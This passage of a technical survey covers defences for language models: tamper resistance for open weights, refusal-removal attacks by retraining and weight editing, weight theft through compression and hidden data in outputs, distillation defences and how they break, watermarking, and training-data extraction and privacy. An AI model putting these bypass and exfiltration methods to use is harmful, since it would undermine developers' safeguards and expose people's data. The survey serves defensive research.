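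"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, where guessing scores 25%. On biosecurity, the undefended Llama 3 8B scored 70.5%. The TAR version scored 28.1%, rising to only 35.2% on average after 26 kinds of retraining. A version trained with an earlier method rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. But TAR also lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

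TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After retraining, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the conversation quality score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, and its protection was uneven against attackers who trained an adapter instead of all the weights.

### Making misuse damage the model

SEAM lets the attacker retrain the model but tries to make the result useless. Let h be the slope of the loss on harmful answers and u the slope of the loss on useful ones. An attacker who takes a small training step of size η to reduce the harmful loss also changes the useful loss by about

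−η × |h| × |u| × cos(h, u)

The cosine is 1 when the two slopes point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. If η is 0.1, the slopes have lengths 1 and 2, and the cosine is −0.5, the useful loss rises by 0.1 with each step. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the cosine as low as possible:

minimise over θ: L_unlearn + α × L_refuse + β × cos(h, u)

The first term raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker has to reduce that loss further and damages the model more in the process. The second trains the model to refuse and also keeps the first from severely degrading it before release. Without the second term, the model's ability fell almost to the level of guessing.

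SEAM reduced Llama 2 7B's average score on four ability tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. The strongest retraining attack then lowered that average to below 30%. Wang and colleagues counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeded 10% while its ability stayed above 30%, and none of the attacks in their main test met both conditions.

Another of their results does meet that definition. They trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the other seven. The weakest attack produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and left the model's ability at 49.7%. The same attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness to 27.1%, so SEAM still helped. They left it to later work to study attacks designed to teach the model a harmful task while preserving its abilities.

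The formula also holds only near the released weights. After many training steps, the two slopes may no longer oppose each other, and the attacker can then repair the model while still training it. *A Few Steps Further* argues that both kinds of defence weaken as training continues.

Other methods change different parts of the model. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise. Vaccine trains the model to tolerate the shifts in activity that harmful retraining causes. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) adds a protective layer near the end of the network, on the assumption that an attacker can't remove it easily. This assumption may not hold because the attacker has the whole model, so the paper suggests fusing the layer with neighbouring computations.

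### How the claims held up

Developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences last only several hundred steps when outside researchers test them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out that the results are hard to compare because each team has chosen its own attacks and measures.

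One study tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, trying 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, or about 7,500 trials. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied with a harmful request. For each pair, the study kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a broad knowledge test. Without that limit, an attack could score well by producing a compliant but useless model. In one case without the limit, an attack cut Qwen3 8B's knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

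All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74, and ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 8B defended with methods that included circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model's knowledge score was only about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. An attacker would have little reason to use such a weak model when better ones are free to download.

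This test measured refusals, where TAR's own results were already modest, rather than hazardous knowledge, where it did best. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, using the settings the defences' developers recommended, and none withstood the full set of attacks without a large loss of ability. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights produced scores of up to 0.88 and 0.93, so size doesn't seem to protect a model.

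Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful. The company with the coding agent could weaken its model's refusals just by fine-tuning the model on the company's own code, so it should test the refusals again afterwards.

Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it before release by retraining it for misuse. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no public evidence that leading developers rigorously measure what their open models can do once someone removes the safeguards.

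### Attacks that need no retraining

TAR and SEAM are both designed to resist an attacker who retrains the model. But a model learns a great deal about harmful subjects in pre-training, so an attacker often only needs to get past its refusals. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tests two ways to do this, editing the weights to weaken refusals and supplying the start of a compliant answer. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of harmful requests.

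| Safeguard | No attack | Start of answer supplied | Weights edited | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM is weak against attackers who edit the weights directly, because its trap works only on those who follow the gradient of the harmful loss. Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR does better because its simulated attacks suppress harmful behaviour more strongly. They found that TAR keeps harmful and harmless requests further apart in the model's internal activity.

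The editing figures apply to a persistent attacker, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it. When they used other requests to choose one version in advance, it succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM and 6% against TAR.

TAR's lead is also less certain than it appears in the table. On another benchmark, the paper gives the attack success rate against TAR as 33% in one place and 77% in another. In a later experiment with a different automatic grader, editing succeeded against TAR 83% of the time on requests from the same collection as the table's. TAR still did better than SEAM in that experiment, but it reduces the model's general knowledge more. It cut Llama's score on a broad knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM cut it to 63.0%.

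Kuo and colleagues then tried a partial fix called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. It simulates an edit during training, much as TAR simulates retraining, and adjusts the weights so that the edited model is less likely to give harmful answers. The later experiment measured how often attacks succeeded with and without ART.

| Safeguard | After retraining | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
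| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART alone | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART alone does nothing against retraining, and even the best combination fails in more than 40% of cases. In a smaller model, ART also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

SEAM barely helped against retraining in this test, although only 10% of the retraining data was harmful. Its developers had reported a harmfulness score of 9.5% after retraining on 20% harmful data. The two tests used different models, graders and training data, so this isn't an exact replication, but a reliable defence should survive such changes.

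### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these methods try to control a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning it. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The filter first checks documents for words from a list of hazardous terms, and passes more than 90% of them without further checks. In the full version, a small language model reads the rest and removes those that seem hazardous. This filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A simpler version removes every document the word list catches, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

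O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the kind of material they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times as much as models defended after training with circuit breakers, with or without latent adversarial training. The researchers left TAR out of the comparison because earlier tests had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made the model less fluent.

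Retraining on unrelated text helps to show why filtering lasts longer. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the circuit-breaker models quickly recovered their knowledge of biological threats, but the filtered models did not. The articles hadn't taught that knowledge, so it must still have been in the circuit-breaker models' weights.

Refusal is a general habit, so training a model on a few examples of compliance can undo it across many subjects. Facts don't generalise this way, so someone teaching a model laboratory techniques needs material on each one.

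That material may be the attacker's main expense. The 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and a few thousand more would add little. The dataset of biological texts and its related tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create. It covers fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and a dataset of the dangerous knowledge itself would probably be harder to assemble.

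Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. An attacker could supply such text with a search tool, although anyone who can find the right document may not need the model's help. Adding circuit breakers made the models much worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that retrained the model and then supplied the abstract with each question.

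Filtering also seems to do little about behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as abusive language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Models trained on data filtered for toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain for misuse. Filtering also can't protect an existing model, because the developer would have to train a new one. O'Brien and colleagues tested only factual knowledge, using fairly small models that they had not trained to hold conversations.

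An October 2026 paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, disputes the central result. It argues that the number of training steps needed to restore an ability depends partly on how the weights are arranged, even among models that behave identically. For example, suppose a model's output depends on the product of two weights, a and b. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output, but a training step changes the product in proportion to a² + b². That sum is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the second model learns about 50 times as fast.

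Rearranging the unfiltered model's weights in a similar way reproduced the filtered model's apparent resistance with little compute. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once this effect is taken into account. This weakens the 10,000-step figure as evidence, because an attacker might find an arrangement of the filtered model's weights that learns faster. The filtered models still scored poorly on biological threats before any attack, so a developer can use filtering to make an open model less dangerous as released, but a step count from one standard attack doesn't guarantee tamper resistance.

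### Making the stolen answers unreliable

*Fool's Gold*, from August 2026, assumes that attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals and tries to make the edited model's answers untrustworthy. Russinovich simulates the edit during training and teaches the edited model to give fluent answers that contain a critical mistake. At the same time, he trains the unedited model to keep refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones normally.

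A harmless test showed that training can tie behaviour to an edit in this way. The model learned to print a marker phrase only after someone had edited it to remove its refusals. The phrase appeared in 0.55% of responses before the edit and 99.98% afterwards.

Seven of the eight models in the main experiment met the targets Russinovich set in advance. After an attack, 51% to 90% of their answers to hazardous requests contained a mistake that would make the procedure fail, according to an automatic grader. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models.

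Attackers can recover some correct answers by repeating a request and combining the answers. With 64 answers per request, this produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests in one model and 62.5% in another, though each test covered only 24 requests. The defence also fails if a clean copy of the model is already public, and it doesn't stop attackers who can get correct information elsewhere. Wrong answers may also be unsafe, and Russinovich says that real use would require closer checks on the false instructions.

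### When the provider keeps the weights

A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can screen the uploaded data, mix in examples of refusals and limit how much the weights change. Afterwards, it can repair the model's safety training and test the result before letting the customer use it. None of this works for downloaded weights, because the attacker controls the training.

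Some defences that fail on open weights may still be useful when customers fine-tune a model through a provider. Hossain and colleagues tested two of them against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, which is closer to what a customer might get past a provider's checks. After they tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama 3 8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against full-strength retraining with an adapter, every model they tested scored 0.82 or higher with either defence.

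A provider has to test how the fine-tuned model behaves, even when it has screened the training data and found nothing wrong. Customers can disguise harmful examples so that each one looks innocent, and some data weakens refusals without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues found that entirely harmless examples could compromise the safety training of models that had learned to follow instructions.

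## Can a model be protected from being copied?

A provider that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can still lose control of the model. An attacker could break in and steal the weight files, or work out some of the weights from the model's answers or the power its chip draws. An attacker could also train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Stealing the files gives the attacker the original model, which they can retrain as freely as any open-weight model. Distillation produces a different model with some of the same abilities, and it is the only one of these methods with extensive evidence of use against leading models.

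### Stealing the files

Encryption protects a model's weights while they are stored or sent between servers. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so someone who controls the server may be able to read them from memory. A secure enclave removes much of this risk by isolating the decrypted weights from the rest of the machine, and the owner can withhold the key until attestation verifies the enclave's software. A flaw in that software could still expose the weights, and Wang and Luan note that leaks through timing or memory access can undermine the secrecy of an encryption key.

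A limit on outgoing data works even after a break-in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. A one-terabyte checkpoint would take about 11.6 days to leave through a limit of one megabyte per second, which gives the owner time to notice. The limit does little to protect small files. If the company with the coding agent had put all its private training into a 100-megabyte adapter, a thief could get it out in 100 seconds.

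A limit on outgoing data also has to leave room for answers to customers, and a thief can hide stolen weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the traffic for hidden data and letting a server send a message only in reply to a request. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that compressing answers would let the owner set a lower limit, because text compresses much better than weights. In the paper's strictest design, the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply to the customer.

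Thieves can also compress a model before copying it out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an ordinary quantised model has to run well straight away, whereas a thief can repair the damage later. Their method replaces small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a short codebook, does the same for the remaining errors, and retrains the model after the theft. They cut a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, about a 14-fold reduction. After retraining on a billion tokens, the model scored 54.9% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 56.5% originally. With that much compression, the one-terabyte checkpoint would take about 20 hours to copy out.

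They also estimate how long a thief would need to smuggle out a model with 1.8 trillion weights inside replies to fake accounts:

days = (model size × compression ratio) / (output per account per day × number of accounts × share of output that can carry hidden data)

The table uses their assumptions of 200,000 fake accounts, a hidden share of one tenth and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. Each percentage is the chance of finishing undetected.

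| Daily output per account | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days (0.2%) | 188 days (83%) |
| Text and one image | 118 days (89%) | 4 days (99.6%) |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days (99.4%) | 4 hours (almost 100%) |

Several of these assumptions favour the thief. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. With 20,000 accounts instead of 200,000, every time in the table would be ten times as long. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, the 188-day theft would succeed 15% of the time. Compressing a model 32-fold also does more damage than the 14-fold compression in the test. At a similar level of compression, the small model's score fell to 48.4%. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell further, from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52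 bits per weight, although it had only a twentieth as much retraining. Brown and colleagues suggest that very large models may be easier to compress, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on how well the models work.

Changing the weights has helped less. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a model to make its weights harder to compress, but gained only 3% to 10%. They also examined a scheme that regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. A thief can undo much of this by converting each piece to a standard form, because some combinations of the weights stay the same through every rearrangement. Recovering one layer took only tens of training steps, but relearning a whole model this way seemed much harder.

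In practice, developers rely on conventional security to protect the weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's summary of the company's document, Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth and requires two people to approve access to weights. It designed these controls to stop criminals and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown exploits. Anthropic also expects that as it makes distillation harder, the incentive to steal weights will grow.

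### Working out weights from the outside

A language model's last layer multiplies a list of internal numbers, h, by a table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × h

Suppose h has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The lists of 32,000 scores can vary in only 4,096 independent directions, however many prompts an attacker sends. The attacker can count these directions to find the model's width and use them to recover W, apart from the choice of coordinates. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that recovered the exact final layer of a production language model through queries alone.

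In the example, that layer has 131 million weights, which would be less than 2% of a model with 7 billion. The attack also needs detailed scores, and many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities because of the risk. Most customers don't need this information, so it is much easier to withhold than the answers themselves.

A running chip also leaks information through its power use, electromagnetic emissions and timing, which depend partly on the numbers it is processing. Researchers have used these side channels to recover the layer structure of neural networks, and in some cases their weights, mostly from small models on devices they could place a probe against. Chips in a data centre are harder to get close to, and they process many customers' requests at once, which makes the signals harder to separate. Defenders can shield the hardware, add random operations, or make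 each calculation take the same time whatever the numbers are. The last two defences slow the model down.

### Copying through questions and answers

Attackers can distill a model without breaking into the developer's systems. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and said that Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning to help train three generations of its Qwen models. In its risk report, Anthropic considers about 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful attack if they also produce a real improvement in risky abilities.

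A competitor made these accusations, and DeepSeek rebutted earlier ones. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the US government has since made similar claims, with the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency naming six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The number of exchanges shows how much a company collected, but it doesn't show how much the company's model learned from them.

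The most valuable material for copying a model is its step-by-step reasoning, called a reasoning trace. Providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI therefore show customers only a summary. Anthropic also returns a coded reference that lets its servers look up the full trace later in the conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and, in new sessions, got Claude to convert them back into full traces. It has since stopped new accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make the model reveal its reasoning.

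### Answers that teach a copy less

Some defences change the answers so that they are still useful to read but bad to train on. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the protected model (the teacher) is choosing each token. They don't know which model (the student) the copier will train, so they use a small proxy model in its place. The method has four steps:

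1. Find the direction, g, in which changing the proxy's weights would most increase its loss on a task such as mathematics.
2. Save a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved a tiny distance, ε, in that direction.
3. Before each token of an answer, run both copies and compare how likely they consider every possible next token.
4. Make the teacher favour tokens that the damaged copy considers more likely than the original does.

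In symbols:

harm(token) = [log p(token; damaged proxy) − log p(token; original proxy)] / ε

score(token) = log p(token; teacher) / τ + λ × harm(token)

Here τ is the temperature, which sets how random the teacher's choices are, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Training on a token changes the student's weights to make that token more likely. If the token is already more likely under the damaged proxy, that change probably moves the weights partly in the direction of the damage. Suppose the teacher would choose one token 60% of the time and another 40%, with τ at 1. If λ × harm is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, the probabilities become 36% and 64%.

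The comparison avoids a separate training calculation for every token in the vocabulary, but it adds two runs of the proxy per token. Savani and colleagues used a proxy with 3 billion weights and a teacher with 7 billion, so the defence added roughly 86% to the computation, judging by the number of weights. With the same proxy and a much larger teacher, that percentage would be small.

The greater drawback is wrong answers. On school maths problems, a setting that left the teacher with 70% accuracy made the student worse than it had been before distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random did the same only after the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. The defence is therefore far better than added randomness, but few customers would accept the drop in accuracy. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) adds that accuracy alone understates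 the harm to customers, because the altered reasoning may also be unnatural or hard to use.

The original test assumed that the copier would ask each question once and train on the answers as given. In that test, a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy came with a drop of about 40% in the student's. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used the same models and data but let the copier edit answers and repeat questions. Deleting repetitive passages from the answers recovered much of the student's loss without any extra queries. Asking again when an answer was wrong, using twice as many queries in total, almost eliminated the loss at the defense's three weakest settings. When the service also let the copier supply the first word of each answer, larger numbers of queries almost eliminated the loss at every setting that left the teacher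 at least 70% accurate.

Honest customers would also have to ask again after a wrong answer. Libon and colleagues calculated how many queries such a customer would need at each strength of the defence, and gave the copier the same number. At the stronger settings, this was enough for the copier to recover nearly all the student's accuracy. A query limit tight enough to stop the copier would therefore stop the honest customer too.

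A copier can also keep training the student after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) distilled a small model from altered answers and then trained it on maths problems with reinforcement learning. At settings that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% and 30%, the student ended up almost as good as one trained on unaltered answers. It was also better than a student trained only with reinforcement learning, so the altered answers had still taught it something useful. The damage to the student lasted only at a setting that cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%.

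Another approach rewrites the reasoning after the teacher has finished. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) aims to keep the rewritten version informative for people. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a large effect on students' accuracy on school maths problems:

| Student | Trained on original reasoning | Trained on rewritten reasoning | Trained on final answers only |
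|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

Discarding the rewritten reasoning doesn't help a copier here. But the table shows the students' scores immediately after distillation, and further training might recover much of the lost performance, as it did for Javaheri and colleagues.

Javaheri and colleagues also tested the summaries that providers already show in place of a model's hidden reasoning. They collected summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and had a weak model expand them into full-length reasoning. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the expanded summaries from the Claude and GPT models did about as well as students trained on the real hidden reasoning. They had no hidden reasoning from Gemini for the same comparison. The students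 had at most 3 billion weights and the tasks were all mathematics, so the result may not hold for large coding agents.

Anthropic's own tests were more favourable. According to ai.rud.is, summarising a model's reasoning and the text between its tool calls clearly reduced what a copy learned about coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic still called these defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypassing, and Javaheri and colleagues point out that its tests ended before any reinforcement learning.

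Copying is hard to prevent because a clear explanation teaches a student model for the same reasons that it helps a person. Leaving steps out of a proof to hinder a copier would also frustrate the mathematician who asked for it. Javaheri and colleagues therefore favour looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, which is an application-layer defence. Account bans have limits too. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool.

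### Proving that someone made a copy

The evidence is stronger for detecting copying than for preventing it, but the strongest public cases rely on traffic records rather than marks in the copied models. In February, Anthropic attributed the copying campaigns using internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and, for MiniMax, timing that matched its product plans. Investigators can use such records to identify who collected the answers, but they need further evidence to show that a particular model was trained on them.

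An owner can hide a watermark in a model's weights in case its files are stolen. Brown and colleagues encode when and where a copy was in use as a 128-bit message, then spread it across one layer through tiny changes to the weights. They choose changes that ordinary training is unlikely to disturb and add an error-correcting code. Computing the watermark took a tenth of a second. They recovered the whole message after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens, but that is only about 1/800 of the training they used to repair a compressed model. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove the watermark, and the owner needs access to the suspected copy's weights to read it.

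The owner of a model can give it a behavioural fingerprint by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret questions, much as an attacker would plant a backdoor. The owner can then check a suspected copy by asking it those questions through an ordinary online service. If an unrelated model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching each answer, ten independent matches would be overwhelming evidence of copying. Backdoors often survive retraining on clean data, so these fingerprints probably would too, but some newer methods for removing backdoors might erase them. A model distilled from the original's answers is unlikely to have the fingerprint, because the copier doesn't know the secret questions to ask.

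A watermark in the teacher's text is more likely to carry over to a student. A secret key marks about half the vocabulary as preferred at each position, and the teacher generates preferred tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on enough of this text may learn a weaker version of this bias, which can still be measurable. In 40,000 tokens from an unrelated model, about 20,000 would be preferred, with a standard deviation of 100. A student that generated preferred tokens 51% of the time would produce 20,400, and an unrelated model would reach that count by chance in about one in 30,000 tests.

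Paraphrasing weakens such watermarks, as Wang and Luan note, because it replaces the tokens that carry the pattern. In the experiment by Javaheri and colleagues, the copier already has another model rewrite every piece of reasoning before training, which would probably remove much of the mark even if the copier weren't trying to remove it. A surviving mark could also have an innocent explanation, since the web contains a lot of chatbot text and a developer may have collected some by accident.

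An inherited watermark would be most useful when account records lead to the wrong company. Anthropic says SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them through intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. Traffic records would identify the intermediaries' accounts but not the company that later trained on the conversations.

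## Can a model be stopped from revealing its training data?

The company with the coding agent has little to lose if someone copies its base model, which anyone can download. But it fine-tuned the model on its private code and lets people query the result, which puts that code at risk. An attacker might try to find out whether a particular file was in the training data (membership inference) or get the model to reproduce the file (extraction). Membership inference can do harm by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' notes, anyone who learned that a man's notes were in the training data would also learn that he had been diagnosed with cancer.

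### Testing whether a record was in the training data

A model usually has a lower loss on text it trained on than on similar new text. But some text is easy to predict anyway, so a low loss proves little. The strongest attacks therefore train other models for comparison. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one such attack, LiRA, which works like this:

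1. Train many comparison models, each on a random half of a large pool of text.
2. Measure the loss on the record in question, both for models that trained on it and for models that didn't.
3. Measure the target model's loss on the same record and see which group it fits better.

The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and settled on 128 comparison models for each attack. They scored the attack by the chance that it ranks a random training record as more likely to be in the training data than a random outside record, so guessing scores 0.5. When models were trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the best score was 0.699, and the score for the largest model was only 0.553. Repetition made the attack easier, with the score rising from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model was trained twice on half the data instead of once on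 all of it. The company's fine-tuning is therefore riskier, since developers often pass over a small dataset several times.

Few attackers could train so many comparison models, but researchers had reported scores of about 0.8 for several attacks that need less computation. Hayes and colleagues explain that those scores came from flawed tests, which counted text from before a model's training cut-off as training data and later text as unseen. An attack could then do well just by recognising newer subjects. In controlled tests, these attacks often barely beat guessing. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) cites a review that found weak or flawed evaluation in many papers on membership attacks against language models. The published scores therefore overstated the threat to text that a large model has seen only once.

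### Recovering the text itself

Extraction is better documented. Researchers usually test for it by giving a model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter book.

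| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less, even though an open-weight model was known to have memorised most of those books. A famous novel probably also appears in the training data many times, in whole or in part, which makes it a much easier target than an email that appears once.

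Studies of extraction can also overstate how much training data a model reveals. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after fine-tuning on other books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measurement is invalid because it counted any matching run of five words, whereas researchers normally require about 37, and pooled 100 outputs for each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries that may have leaked the book's wording. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, hundreds of words long, were genuine.

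Researchers can correct for coincidence by running the same test on text the model can't have seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues did this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) with OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage from its training data, the model produced the next ten tokens exactly in 7.5% of cases, versus about 1.8% for comparable passages outside the training data. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

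A model can also memorise text that nobody could extract in practice. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage could show memorisation. Someone who already has the passage and can see the model's token probabilities could detect the memorisation, but no realistic number of queries would make the model generate the passage.

People can also receive memorised text without trying to extract it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the outputs of three open models against their full training data. At most 0.03% of outputs were copies of 50 tokens or more when the prompt was an ordinary sentence, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% when it was the start of a training document. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as they did under attack, but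 most of it was duplicated licences, code and templates.

### Removing duplicates

Models memorise repeated text most readily, so developers can reduce leakage by removing duplicates before training. They can find exact copies by comparing hashes, and near copies by looking for documents that share many short runs of words.

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how repetition in fine-tuning data affects how much a model reveals. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, each between 1 and 50 times, and prompted the fine-tuned models with the text just before each one. The table shows the fewest repetitions at which this recovered at least half of the planted values. The last two columns cover two kinds of protected training, explained below.

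| Model | Ordinary training | Gradient limits only | Gradient limits and noise (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma 1B | Never | Never | Never |

The repeats in this experiment were exact copies, so removing duplicates would have left each value in the data only once. In real data, a phone number may appear at the bottom of 50 different emails, and a tool that compares whole documents will keep all 50. A developer can search for phone numbers and mask them, but it's harder to find every sentence that reveals someone's illness.

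### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee, much as a certified defence does against hostile inputs. It requires randomness in training and compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, give the standard definition. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes S,

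chance of S after training on D ≤ e^ε × chance of S after training on D′ + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The guarantee holds whatever an attacker does with the finished model, including reading its weights.

To apply this to membership inference, let S be the outcome "the attacker says the record was in the training data". If the record wasn't there, this is a false positive. If the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 1%, then, ignoring δ, the chance of identifying a record that was there is at most e^ε × 1%. With ε = 2, that is 7.39 × 1%, or about 7.4%.

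With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the same formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which has no effect because the rate can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the answer "not in the data" gives a limit slightly below 100%. An attacker with a 1% false positive rate gives that answer for 99% of absent records, so must also give it for at least 99% / 2,981, or about 0.03%, of the records that were present. The attacker could still identify up to 99.97% of the records that were present.

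| ε | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

These are limits on the best conceivable attack, and real attacks usually do much worse. A large ε that barely limits membership inference can still make extraction of a hard-to-guess secret very unlikely. Suppose one training record contains a random ten-digit number. Without that record, an attacker's single guess would be right once in 10 billion tries. With ε = 8, training on the record could raise that chance to at most about 3 in 10 million, plus δ.

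### Training with noise

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes how each training step uses the slopes of the loss, which together make up the gradient:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
3. Shrink any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, C.
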